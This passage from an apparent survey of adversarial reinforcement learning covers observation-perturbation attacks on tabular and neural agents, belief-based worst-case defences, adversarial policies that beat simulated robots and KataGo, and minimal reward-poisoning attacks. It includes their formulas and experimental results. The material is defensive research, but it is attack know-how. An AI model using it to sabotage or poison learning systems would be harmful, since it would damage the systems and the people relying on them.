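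Memory helps because a false observation may be inconsistent with earlier ones. On the small grid, Zhang and colleagues gave a planning program the attacker's strategy, and it found a policy with eight memory states that earned almost the full reward. This defence requires knowing the attacker's strategy in advance. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time, but that finding the best defence against an attacker who adapts is NP-hard in general.

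### Sensors sorted into bins

Suppose a table divides a pole's angle, which runs from −12° to 12°, into six bins of 4°. A reading of 2° can move by almost 2° in either direction without changing the row, but a reading of 3.95° needs a shift of only 0.05°. If readings are spread evenly over a bin of width w with a neighbour on each side, an attacker who can shift each reading by up to ε, where ε is less than w/2, can change the row for a fraction 2ε/w of the readings, or 5% for these 4° bins when ε is 0.1°.

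This fraction grows with the number of sensors, because crossing one edge is enough to change the row. If each sensor is independently near an edge 5% of the time, the attacker can change the row 19% of the time with four sensors and 64% of the time with twenty.

Many of these crossings are harmless. The neighbouring row may hold the same action, or the two actions may be about equally good at that point. A small shift is more dangerous if the edge marks a real change in the situation, such as the point past which braking is too late.

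The placement of the edges matters too. The six-bin table has an edge at 0°, where a well-balanced pole spends much of its time, so a tiny shift can reverse the agent's push. With five bins of 4.8°, the middle bin runs from −2.4° to 2.4° and the same shift usually does nothing. Wide bins protect against small shifts but discard information the agent could have used. In this case, the agent can't tell a pole leaning 2° to the left from one leaning 2° to the right.

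With narrow bins, the attacker may always have several rows to choose from. If three bins are within reach on each sensor, there are 81 possible rows for four sensors and about 3.5 billion for twenty, which is too many to check at every step. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, an attacker that learns which readings to report only needs to be able to run the agent and doesn't need a gradient from it.

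### Attacks on a 5-by-5 grid

Venkatesh and colleagues measured the damage on a grid of 25 cells. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the gold, −10 for hitting the bomb and −1 for every other move. Rewards are undiscounted and an episode stops after 1,000 steps, so trapping the agent in a loop lowers its total reward far more than steering it into the bomb. The attacker can report the true cell or any cell next to it.

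The experiment used 500 tables, each trained from a different random seed. Without an attack, standard Q-learning had a mean return of 7.35, which means it reached the gold in a few moves. The attackers were deep Q-networks that had learned which cell to report. Against three attackers trained on standard Q-learning agents, the mean return fell to −612.

Venkatesh and colleagues also tested every table under 22 conditions (21 learned attackers and no attack) and kept each table's lowest score. For standard Q-learning, these scores averaged −969, close to the lowest possible score of about −1,000, so for almost every table at least one attacker could keep the agent from finishing most of its episodes.

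A better attacker might do more damage. Venkatesh and colleagues trained each attacker against a single table and then reused it on all 500, although the grid is small enough to calculate the worst attack on each table exactly. Results also varied a good deal between attackers, with a standard deviation of 158 across the means for the three trained on standard Q-learning, so testing only one of them could have been misleading.

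The one-cell shift allowed to the attacker is also large for such a small map. It is a fifth of the grid's width and as far as the agent can move in one step. The scores show that an agent with a correct table can fail almost completely, but they do not show how well such an agent would perform if the error were small compared with the distances that matter in its task.

### Choosing the best worst case

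The same experiment tested a defence from Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. Instead of trusting the report, the agent keeps a set M of cells it might really be in, called its belief. For each action it finds the lowest Q-value over these cells, and it takes the action for which this lowest value is highest:

π = argmax over a of [ min over m in M of Q(m,a) ]

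Suppose the agent could be in cell A or cell B. Moving right is worth 10 in A and −10 in B, and moving up is worth 8 in A and 7 in B. A greedy agent that receives a report of A moves right. An agent using the worst-case rule scores right at −10 and up at 7, so it moves up. Moving up is worth 2 less than moving right if the report is true and 17 more if it is false.

The simplest choice of M is the reported cell and its neighbours, but the agent can often narrow this down using its history. To do this, it starts with the whole grid as M. After each report, it removes every cell too far from the reported one to be the true cell. It then works out where its next action would lead from each remaining cell. If the agent knows the environment's rules, M always contains the true cell.

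Suppose M consists of a cell in open space and its four neighbours, and the agent moves right. All five candidates move right with it. If the next report is one cell above the centre of the new group, only two candidates are close enough to the reported cell to remain.

In Sun and Zheng's test, a deep agent moved through a continuous maze while an attacker shifted its observed position by up to 0.5. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, estimated the possible true positions (the belief). The worst-case rule alone scored −71, the belief alone scored 45.7, and the two together scored 176. Each score is a mean over only ten episodes, with standard deviations of 91 and 134 for the two partial versions, but the full method's lead over both is large.

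Sun and Zheng also use worst-case reasoning in training. In the update target, they replace the highest Q-value at the next state with the best worst-case Q-value over the cells the agent might have reached. The Q-values are not guaranteed to converge under this update.

Venkatesh and colleagues separated the effect of the training target from that of the action rule. They trained copies of the standard tables further under attack, some with the worst-case target and some with the ordinary one, and tested each copy with both action rules. The table below gives mean returns over 500 seeds.

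| Training | Action rule | No attack | Own attackers | Worst of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | Greedy | 7.35 | −612 | −969 |
| Under attack, ordinary target | Greedy | 7.45 | −564 | −950 |
| Under attack, ordinary target | Worst-case | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| Under attack, worst-case target | Greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Under attack, worst-case target | Worst-case | −687 | −435 | −744 |

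Training under attack with the ordinary target made little difference. The updates use the true states, so the attack changes which cells the agent visits but not the values it is trying to learn.

Most of the improvement came from the action rule. In the worst of the 22 conditions, switching from the greedy to the worst-case action rule helped on 89.6% of seeds for tables trained with the worst-case target and on 76.4% for those trained with the ordinary target. With the worst-case action rule, the worst-case target gave a further gain on 65.4% of seeds.

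When an agent used a belief set, the attackers in the "own attackers" column had access to it. They reduced the fully defended agent's mean return to −435 with this access, but only to −159 without it. Sun and Zheng had left open the problem of building an attacker that exploits the belief, and their defence looks much stronger against attackers that can't.

### The cost without an attacker

The fully defended agent did worse with no attacker (−687) than against its own attackers (−435). On 268 of the 500 seeds, having no attacker was the worst of the 22 conditions. In 69.7% of the unattacked episodes that Venkatesh and colleagues logged, the agent was still moving around the grid when it ran out of time.

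The table's values were usually sound, since the agent's median return without an attack was 7.09 when it acted greedily on them. The problem was the worst-case rule, which had to choose from an average of 3.64 possible cells without an attack, but only 2.53 under attack.

The geometry of the grid explains much of this difference. In open space, a true report matches the position the agent expected, so all five candidates remain possible. A false report is more likely to conflict with the agent's history, which rules out some candidates. True reports therefore tend to leave the agent less certain of its position, and near the bomb it may avoid a good route because one of the remaining candidates makes that route look dangerous.

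On these averages, the full defence is worth using only if an attacker is present in more than about 80% of episodes. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest applying the worst-case rule only when the belief is large or the greedy agent's best actions have similar values. The first condition could backfire on this grid, because the belief is larger when the reports are honest.

Sun and Zheng derive a limit on the cost of their method. The true state and the worst state the agent imagines are each within ε of the reported state, so they can be up to 2ε apart. If rewards and transition probabilities change gradually with distance, the gap between the best values without an attack and the values the defended agent achieves under attack eventually stays below

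[(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)²] × 2εγ [l_r + l_p |S| R_max/(1 − γ)]

where l_r and l_p limit how fast rewards and transition probabilities change, |S| is the number of states and R_max is the largest reward. The limit shrinks in proportion to ε, but it is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the first factor alone is 19,900. The result does not apply to the 5-by-5 grid at all, because γ is 1 there.

The loss of performance was much smaller in other experiments. Without an attack, Sun and Zheng's agent scored 163 in the continuous maze, compared with 156.5 for a standard deep Q-network. Their version for images scored 19.9 in Pong, where the standard network scored 21. The maze is 10 units wide, so a shift of up to 0.5 is up to 5% of its width. Venkatesh and colleagues think that the large budget explains the large loss on their grid, but they have not tested this on a larger grid.

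### The same grid with a neural network

Venkatesh and colleagues also built a continuous version of the grid, in which a network receives the agent's position as two numbers. Each move covers 0.5 units on a map 5 units wide, and the attacker can shift each coordinate by up to 0.25. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. A barrier and a second bomb beside the gold make the route harder.

The experiment compared a standard network with two defended agents that both used the worst-case rule. One kept a box of possible positions as its belief and updated it from the known rules of movement. The other had no memory, so it considered the whole area around each report. The table gives mean returns over ten seeds.

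| Attack | Standard network | Worst-case rule with belief | Worst-case rule without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.08 | 3.67 | −0.55 |
| Random noise | 4.34 | 4.37 | 0.26 |
| Ten-step gradient attack | 4.06 | 4.02 | −2.86 |
| Search over 32 positions | −20.75 | 1.98 | −26.02 |
| Learned attacker | −18.12 | 1.34 | −28.22 |

A search over 32 false positions reduced the standard network's return to −20.75, although the network appeared robust under the gradient attack. The gradient attack lowers the value that the network assigns, at the false position, to the action it originally preferred. This changed the greedy action on 28% of visited states, but the replacement was often nearly as good. The search instead minimises Q(s, π(s̃)), the value in the true state s of the action the agent would take at the false position s̃.

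The search uses no gradients and would work just as well on a table. The network has only two inputs, so its failure can't be the result of many tiny changes adding up. Much of the damage probably occurs because neighbouring positions call for different actions, as on the tabular grid.

The scores do not show whether the network or the table was more robust, because on the tabular grid a trapped agent can lose ten times as much and the attacker can shift the position by a whole cell instead of a quarter of one.

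The worst-case rule also worked on networks without special training. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced, and the maximum score is 500. With observation errors of up to 0.05, standard networks averaged 291 under random noise and 300 under a search attack. Venkatesh and colleagues left the weights unchanged but replaced greedy choice with the worst-case rule, using a belief box computed from the equations of motion. The score was then 500 in both tests.

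Even with this defence, errors of up to 0.10 in the pole's angle and speed reduced the score to 140 under the worst of nine constant shifts, in a test with only two seeds. The defence also requires a model of the environment and more computation. In the main CartPole experiment, each decision took about 34 times as long as a greedy one, compared with 6.8 times on the tabular grid.

### Radial-basis agents in 2017

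An older experiment seems to support the view that simpler agents are harder to fool. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compares a double deep Q-network with Q-learning based on radial basis functions. A double deep Q-network uses one network to choose the next action and another to evaluate it, which reduces overestimation. The agents were tested on CartPole, where an observation has only four numbers, and Mountain Car, where it has only two and an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill.

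A radial-basis agent places a set of centres cᵢ across the state space and computes

Q(s,a) = Σ wᵢ exp(−‖s − cᵢ‖²/2σ²)

with a separate set of weights wᵢ for each action. Each centre contributes most to states close to it, and its influence fades smoothly with distance.

Pattanaik and colleagues tested several attacks. The simplest draws random perturbations and keeps the one that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state. A stronger version samples along the gradient direction that makes the agent's worst action more likely. Both did more damage than the earlier attack by Huang and colleagues, which only makes the preferred action less likely. The radial-basis agent withstood the attacks better than the deep network in both tasks.

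They suggest that smoothness explains the difference. Their network used rectified linear units, which make its output piecewise linear, and they argue that it may be "jerky", while the radial-basis function interpolates smoothly. Their settings make the radial-basis agent very smooth. For CartPole, each function had a variance of 2/9 (a standard deviation of about 0.47) on inputs scaled from 0 to 1, so each centre influences a large part of the state space.

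Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, also find that smoother policies are less vulnerable, which gives the explanation some theoretical support. But smooth Q-values do not guarantee a stable choice of action, because a small change in the observation can reverse the order of two actions with almost equal values. Linear pieces alone also do not make a network's output change abruptly, since a piecewise linear function can be nearly flat.

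The experiment did not isolate smoothness from other differences between the agents. The deep network learned with a replay buffer and a target network, which radial-basis agents typically don't use. The network also trained for 50,000 steps in CartPole and 40,000 in Mountain Car, while the radial-basis agent trained for 40,000 and 60,000. A fairer test would vary the smoothness of one kind of agent and keep everything else the same.

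Pattanaik and colleagues plot each agent's reward as a fraction of its own reward without an attack, so every curve starts at 1. An agent that played badly even without an attack could look robust because it had little reward to lose.

The attacks were also weak by later standards. When Zhang and colleagues tested a critic-based attack from the same 2017 work on simulated robots, it lowered an unprotected HalfCheetah agent's return from 7,117 to 5,761, while a learned attacker lowered the return to −660. Pattanaik and colleagues did not test the radial-basis agent against a learned attacker.

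Even if the result holds, it is weak evidence about tables. Radial-basis learning is linear function approximation with heavily overlapping features, so states share weights, and it has an input gradient. A table of binned readings jumps at the edge of each bin, so it is less smooth than either agent in the experiment. If smoothness protected the radial-basis agent, a table would lack that protection.

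No later study appears to have repeated the comparison. For example, *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* (Liu and Lee, 2024) examines only deep algorithms.

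## Opponents that exploit a trained agent

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make one particular agent, the victim, fail. It can influence what the victim observes only by acting in the same environment. For example, a driver can swerve in front of another car but can't add noise to its camera image. Against an adversarial policy, the victim chooses badly in the real situation, whereas in an observation attack it often takes an action that would be right if the false observation were true.

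### Training against a frozen victim

In a two-player game, the next state depends on both players' actions. Write T(s′ | s,a,b) for its probability when the attacker takes action a and the victim takes action b. If the victim has stopped learning, it chooses b with fixed probabilities π(b|s), so the attacker faces the transition probabilities

P(s′ | s,a) = Σ π(b|s) T(s′ | s,a,b)

where the sum is over the victim's actions. As with false observations, the attacker can solve the resulting Markov decision process by reinforcement learning, here with a reward for each win, whether the victim uses a table or a network.

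Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, applied this method to simulated robots that compete in simple sports. They argue that a frozen victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a policy and then stop its training. The victims had learned by self-play, training against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) found in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* that an attacker can learn even faster if it can read the victim's activations.

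### Robots that win by falling over

In one of the games, a two-legged runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of matches, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the blocker's posture affected the runner through its observations by replacing the part of the runner's input that describes the opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. With this change, the runner won 99% of its matches against the adversary but did worse than before against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78%. The adversary was exploiting information that helps the runner in normal play. An ideal reasoner would never do worse with an extra observation, because it could ignore it.

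Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of matches in this game, so odd behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner. Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the victim's activations in normal matches and used it to measure how unusual the activations were against other opponents. The adversary produced the most unusual activations, but those produced by the random opponent were nearly as unusual. Unusual activations therefore do not fully explain why the victim loses.

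In sumo wrestling, the attack was much weaker between four-legged robots, where the victim observes 15 numbers describing its opponent's joints, than between humanoids, where it observes 24. Gleave and colleagues see this as support for the idea that large observations make agents easier to attack. However, four-legged robots are also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of observation size. Results also varied among the humanoids. A kneeling attacker made one victim fall in 88% of matches, but it won only 62% and 45% against two others, less often than ordinary opponents did.

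Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. A runner trained only on the adversary forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker, and one trained on both lost 57% of matches to the ordinary blocker, about ten percentage points more than before. New adversaries trained from scratch against either version won at least as often as the first adversary had. But they used a different method, lying where the runner would trip over them, so the extra training may have removed the confusion and left a physical weakness.

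### A superhuman Go program

These robots were not skilled by human standards, so a better agent might have resisted exploitation. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than their opponent.

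KataGo learned by self-play. Its network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo explores possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search, using the network to evaluate each new position. Searching more positions makes it stronger.

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker in much the same way, but against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the attacker learned only from its own moves. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but could not read the weights, a level of access between black-box and white-box. The attacker started with random weights and first played older, weaker versions of KataGo.

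The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker was ahead at that point under the scoring rules for computer play. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against a protected version of KataGo, found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large group of stones in a closed loop, then slowly surrounded the loop and captured it. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training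 this attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. A single scale of skill can't describe these results, so a program's record against strong players is a poor guide to how it will do against an opponent trained to beat it.

People can also use the strategy. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given that advantage would almost never lose. The trained attacker did much worse against Go programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but human players have beaten both with the looped-group strategy.

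### Defences and new attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a looped-group attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network searching 32 positions per move. But after the attacker was trained further, it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

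*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one of the two, the victim and an attacker took turns training for nine rounds, with 18% of the victim's games played against the latest attacker. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table also includes the 27% result from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI. All the attackers in the table used looped groups.

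| Victim | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 network, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023 network, trained on loops | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network, trained on loops | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 network, trained on loops | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

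The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows do not rank the defences. The May 2024 network was stronger than the December 2023 one, so its higher loss rate probably reflects a better attacker. The transformer was also a weaker player and needed to search about 32,768 positions per move to match top humans.

The defences made attacks require more computation. After the nine rounds, the victim lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with under 5% of the victim's computation, beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions per move but in only 4% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. However, each defence protected against too narrow a range of attacks. To a human, the loops that beat the defended networks look much like the original ones and are no harder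 to handle. They differ mainly in the small group of stones inside. A human expert could still carry out several of the attacks.

One attacker also found a weakness unrelated to loops. It got the December 2023 network to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board blocked the recapture. This "gift attack" won 91% of games when the network searched 512 positions per move, but was less effective when it searched more deeply.

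How well retraining works as a defence also depends on who the attacker is. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attacks through third parties that are not the victim's opponents. It found that PATROL, a retraining method based on game theory, worked well with one victim and one adversary in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but the method's theory does not extend to the multi-party case.

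### The position in 2025 and 2026

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The original looped-group attacker beat a purely convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed network in 24%. These games started from 24 recorded positions that already contained a loop, and the attacker had not trained against either network. This shows that the mixed network evaluates known loops better, but a new attacker might find others, as new attackers did against each of the earlier defences.

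KataGo gained transformer networks in 2026. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that they play better and misread complicated fights less often. In the past, stronger play has not made agents resistant to adversarial policies, and nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained attacker.

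Top players believe the weakness can still be exploited. The champion Ke Jie said that people could now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report from August. Winning by ordinary means is much harder. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But Shin started with a two-stone advantage, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

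### Why a strong network misjudges some positions

The usual explanation for why such opponents succeed is that self-play visits few of the possible states, the network still gives confident values in the unvisited ones, and an opponent can steer play into them.

The first is true but too broad. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and a trillion games of 300 moves would visit at most 3 × 10¹⁴ of them, yet KataGo plays very well in many positions it has never seen. Its play depends on whether training covers each kind of position well enough for the network to generalise. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that programs like KataGo struggle to judge looped groups, which are normally very rare. Training on a small number of looped positions worked against the original attacker, which fits this account. The later attacks show that the network did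 not generalise well even from one loop to another.

Self-play may make such gaps worse. If both players misjudge loops in the same way, neither tries to capture one, so they don't lose games in a way that would correct the error. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause because the transformer had the weakness too. However, Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from a million human games instead of self-play, and it still lost most games that started with a loop. The rarity of loops in the training games may therefore matter more than who played those games, although this network was much smaller than KataGo's.

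KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning in games it lost are direct evidence for the second premise. They were typically above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. The network learns to predict results, but its estimate doesn't show how many similar positions it was trained on. Search can correct the error if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture, but otherwise it relies on the same faulty estimates. This would explain why more search lowered the attackers' win rates but didn't stop them from winning.

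The third premise distinguishes an adversarial policy from bad luck. The attacker controls only half of the moves, and KataGo has to build the loop itself. Random play almost never leads a victim into such a trap, as the matches between robots showed, but an attacker trained against the victim learns which moves lead it there. The gift attack shows that the trap need not look unusual. Similar shapes occur in ordinary games, where the rule against repetition seldom matters, so the network has seen many examples of the shape but almost none in which the rule changes the outcome.

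### Unvisited rows in a table

A table can't generalise. If training never reaches a state, that state's row keeps its initial values, usually zeros. When all four values are equal, a greedy agent takes whichever action its code lists first, so it may play worse than a network would in the same state.

Partly filled rows can be more misleading. Suppose the agent has tried three actions in a state and learned values of −0.2, −0.3 and −0.5, while the fourth still has its initial value of 0. A greedy agent will choose the fourth action because its value is highest, even though it has never tried it. An opponent who can steer play into this state knows which move the agent will make, and that move could be disastrous for the agent.

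But with a table, it is easy to detect entries that training never updated. The program can keep a visit count N(s,a), which rises by one each time training updates the entry for action a in state s. During play, a count of zero means that the value is only a starting guess, so the agent can exclude that action, search ahead or hand control to a person. KataGo provides no such count with its 99% estimate in a looped position.

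The warning would be useless in a large game. A table for Go would be too large to store, and even if it could be stored, almost every position after the opening would have a visit count of zero. The agent would give the warning on nearly every move, including many harmless ones that a network handles well. Visit counts are informative only where training can cover most of the states an opponent could reach.

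For a network, the nearest equivalent is a measure of how unusual its activations are, like the one used on the robots. That measure would have flagged the adversary, but also some harmless opponents. In humanoid sumo, for instance, other ordinary opponents produced activations as unusual as the random opponent did.

A new opponent can make a tabular agent's value estimate wrong even for an action it has tried many times, because the transition probabilities depend on how the opponent plays. Suppose an action wins 1 if the opponent replies on the left and loses 1 if the opponent replies on the right. If the training opponent replies on the left 90% of the time, the estimate settles near 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Against an attacker who always replies on the right, the action is worth −1.

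Opponents can exploit deep agents too. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) tests two published agents that defend a simulated computer network, using an altered version of the standard intruder. The altered intruder had the same actions but chose some of them with different probabilities and concentrated on machines it already controlled. One defender's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and the other's from −136 to −843. The researchers designed these changes by hand, without training an attacker. Some of the extra loss may have occurred because the altered intruder would do more damage against any defender.

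### Predictable play

In some games, a table can be exploited even if every value in it is correct. Rock-paper-scissors has a single state and three actions, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Against an opponent who chooses uniformly at random, all three actions are worth exactly 0. In a learned table, the values will differ slightly by chance, such as 0.02 for rock and −0.01 for the other two. A greedy agent then plays rock every time, and an opponent who notices can win every round with paper. Visit counts don't help detect this weakness, because the agent visits the only state in every round.

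Wang and colleagues define exploitability as the amount by which the best possible opponent beats the value of the game under optimal play. In rock-paper-scissors that value is 0. If an agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the opponent gains p₁ − p₃ on average by playing paper, p₂ − p₁ with scissors and p₃ − p₂ with rock. The exploitability is

max(p₁ − p₃, p₂ − p₁, p₃ − p₂)

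In rock-paper-scissors, any deterministic policy, such as always playing rock, has the maximum exploitability of 1. Exploitability falls to 0.1 for an agent that plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, and it is 0 only when all three probabilities are equal.

More learning does not solve the problem as long as the agent acts greedily. With a learning rate of 0.7, one loss lowers the value of rock from 0.02 to about −0.69, and the agent switches to another action. An attacker who knows the table and the update rule can predict the switch and win the next round.

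The remedy is to store action probabilities instead of always choosing the action with the highest value. Both tables and networks can do this. A family of methods called counterfactual regret minimisation computes such mixed strategies, and a program based on it has beaten professional poker players. The weakness therefore comes from acting predictably, however the agent stores its values. Predictability doesn't explain KataGo's defeats, because in Go both players see the whole board and a deterministic policy can be optimal.

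Evidence on tabular agents in games of this kind is limited. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests agents trained by self-play, from tabular Q-learning to deep networks, in games that include small versions of poker. The attacker removes actions from the victim's options, which gives it more power than an opponent has. All the types of agent proved brittle. Within one family of poker games, the advantage of well-chosen removals over random ones grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. A direct comparison would require training adversarial policies against a tabular agent and a deep network in the same small game, where the exploitability of both could be calculated exactly.

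## Poisoned rewards and training updates

An adversarial policy exploits what an agent has already learned, while reward poisoning changes what it learns. The attacker falsifies some of the agent's rewards but leaves its observations and learning algorithm intact. For example, if a shopping site learns from clicks which products to recommend, anyone who can produce fake clicks can poison its rewards. Some attackers only want the agent to perform badly, while others want it to learn a particular policy, called the target policy.

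### The cheapest false rewards

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studied an attacker who edits a finished set of records before a tabular agent learns from it. Each record holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The attacker knows the records and the learning method but can change only the rewards. The agent averages the recorded rewards for each state-action pair to estimate its reward, and estimates the transition probabilities from how often each next state occurs. It then computes the best policy for this estimated environment.

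Write r⁰ for the original rewards, r for the altered ones and π† for the target policy. The attacker looks for the rewards that minimise

‖r − r⁰‖ₚ

while ensuring that, in every state s and for every action a other than the target action,

Q(s,π†(s)) ≥ Q(s,a) + m

Here Q satisfies the Bellman equation with the altered rewards, and the positive margin m makes the target policy the only optimal one. The size of the attack is the sum of the absolute reward changes when p = 1 and their Euclidean length when p = 2. Because the target action has the highest value in every state, Q(s′,π†(s′)) can replace the maximum in the Bellman equation. This makes all the conditions linear, so standard software can find the smallest attack.

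An attacker who can change rewards by any amount can make a tabular agent learn any policy. The attacker first chooses the Q-values the agent should learn, with a positive number m for every target action and 0 for every other action. The best value in every state is then m, so the next state always contributes γm. The Bellman equation therefore requires a reward of (1 − γ)m for target actions and −γm for all others. If the attacker replaces the recorded rewards with these values, the agent learns the target policy. This works because a table has room for a separate reward for every state-action pair.

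A cheaper attack usually exists. Let D be the largest amount by which a target action's original Q-value falls short of what the attacker needs, including the margin. The minimum cost then lies between

½(1 − γ) D n^(1/p) and ½(1 + γ) D T^(1/p)

where T is the number of records and n is the number of records for the rarest state-action pair. The lower limit holds because changing every estimated reward by at most x changes every Q-value by at most x/(1 − γ), so a target action can gain at most twice that on its rival. For the upper limit, the attacker raises the target actions' Q-values by D/2 and lowers the others by D/2, which never requires changing a reward by more than (1 + γ)D/2.

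### An example with two states

Ma and colleagues' smallest example has two states, A and B, and in each the agent can stay or move to the other. Staying earns a reward of 1, moving earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The data contain one record for each of the four state-action pairs. Staying forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and moving once and then staying has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent should always stay.

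The attacker wants the agent to move every time, with a margin of 1. The smallest attack, measured by Euclidean distance, swaps the rewards so that staying earns 0 and moving earns 1. Moving then has a value of 10 and staying has a value of 9. Each of the four rewards changes by 1, so the attack has a Euclidean size of √4 = 2. Since D = 10 − 9 + 1 = 2, the general bounds on this size are 0.1 and 3.8.

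The rewards from the general proof, 0.1 for moving and −0.9 for staying, would also work, but the change would have a Euclidean norm of 2.69. An attacker could also lower both rewards for staying from 1 to −1 and leave the rewards for moving alone. That change has a norm of 2.83 but alters only two records, which may be harder to notice.

Ma and colleagues also attacked two larger grids. In one, the attack made the agent take a different route to the goal by changing the rewards by a Euclidean length of 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. In the other, it sent the agent to a more distant goal with a change of only 0.38, compared with 11.09. Both limits on the size of the change are proportional to D, so a small change is enough when the target policy is already almost as good as the best one.

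Environment poisoning changes the transition probabilities instead of the rewards. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) point out in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* that the attacker must know the environment and be able to alter it, which is often unrealistic. Environment poisoning can also be less powerful than reward poisoning. In the two-state example, no change to the transitions can make "always move" the best policy, because moving gives a reward of 0 wherever it leads, while staying gives an immediate reward of 1.

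### When shared weights block an attack

Ma and colleagues also attacked an agent that controls a simulated vehicle without using a table. The agent assumes that the vehicle's motion is linear and that losses are quadratic. The attack diverted the vehicle to a point one unit from its destination. Over 400 records, the changes to the rewards had a norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. The attacker's choice of policy was limited, because this kind of agent always learns a force that is a linear function of position and velocity, and some linear policies are not optimal for any loss it can represent.

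Shared weights can make a target policy impossible to achieve, as the following example (not from the paper) shows. The two states and γ = 0.9 stay the same, but the agent now estimates rewards using a single weight θ. The estimated reward is θ for staying in A and for moving in B, and is fixed at 0 for moving in A and for staying in B. The attacker again wants "always move" with a margin of 1.

If the agent always moves, it receives θ on every second step. The value of B is then θ/(1 − 0.81) and the value of A is 0.9 times that, so B is worth θ/1.9 more than A. For moving to beat staying by 1 in each state, the attacker needs

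- in A: 0.9θ/1.9 − θ ≥ 1, so θ ≤ −1.9
- in B: θ − 0.9θ/1.9 ≥ 1, so θ ≥ 1.9

No value of θ meets both conditions, even with a smaller margin, because θ would have to be negative for A and positive for B. Whatever false rewards the attacker puts in the records, this agent can't learn to prefer moving in both states.

The same restriction prevents the agent from learning the right policy, "always stay", even from unpoisoned data, because that policy requires a positive θ in A and a negative one in B. A restriction protects an agent only if it excludes the attacker's policy and still allows a good one.

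### A test for linear problems

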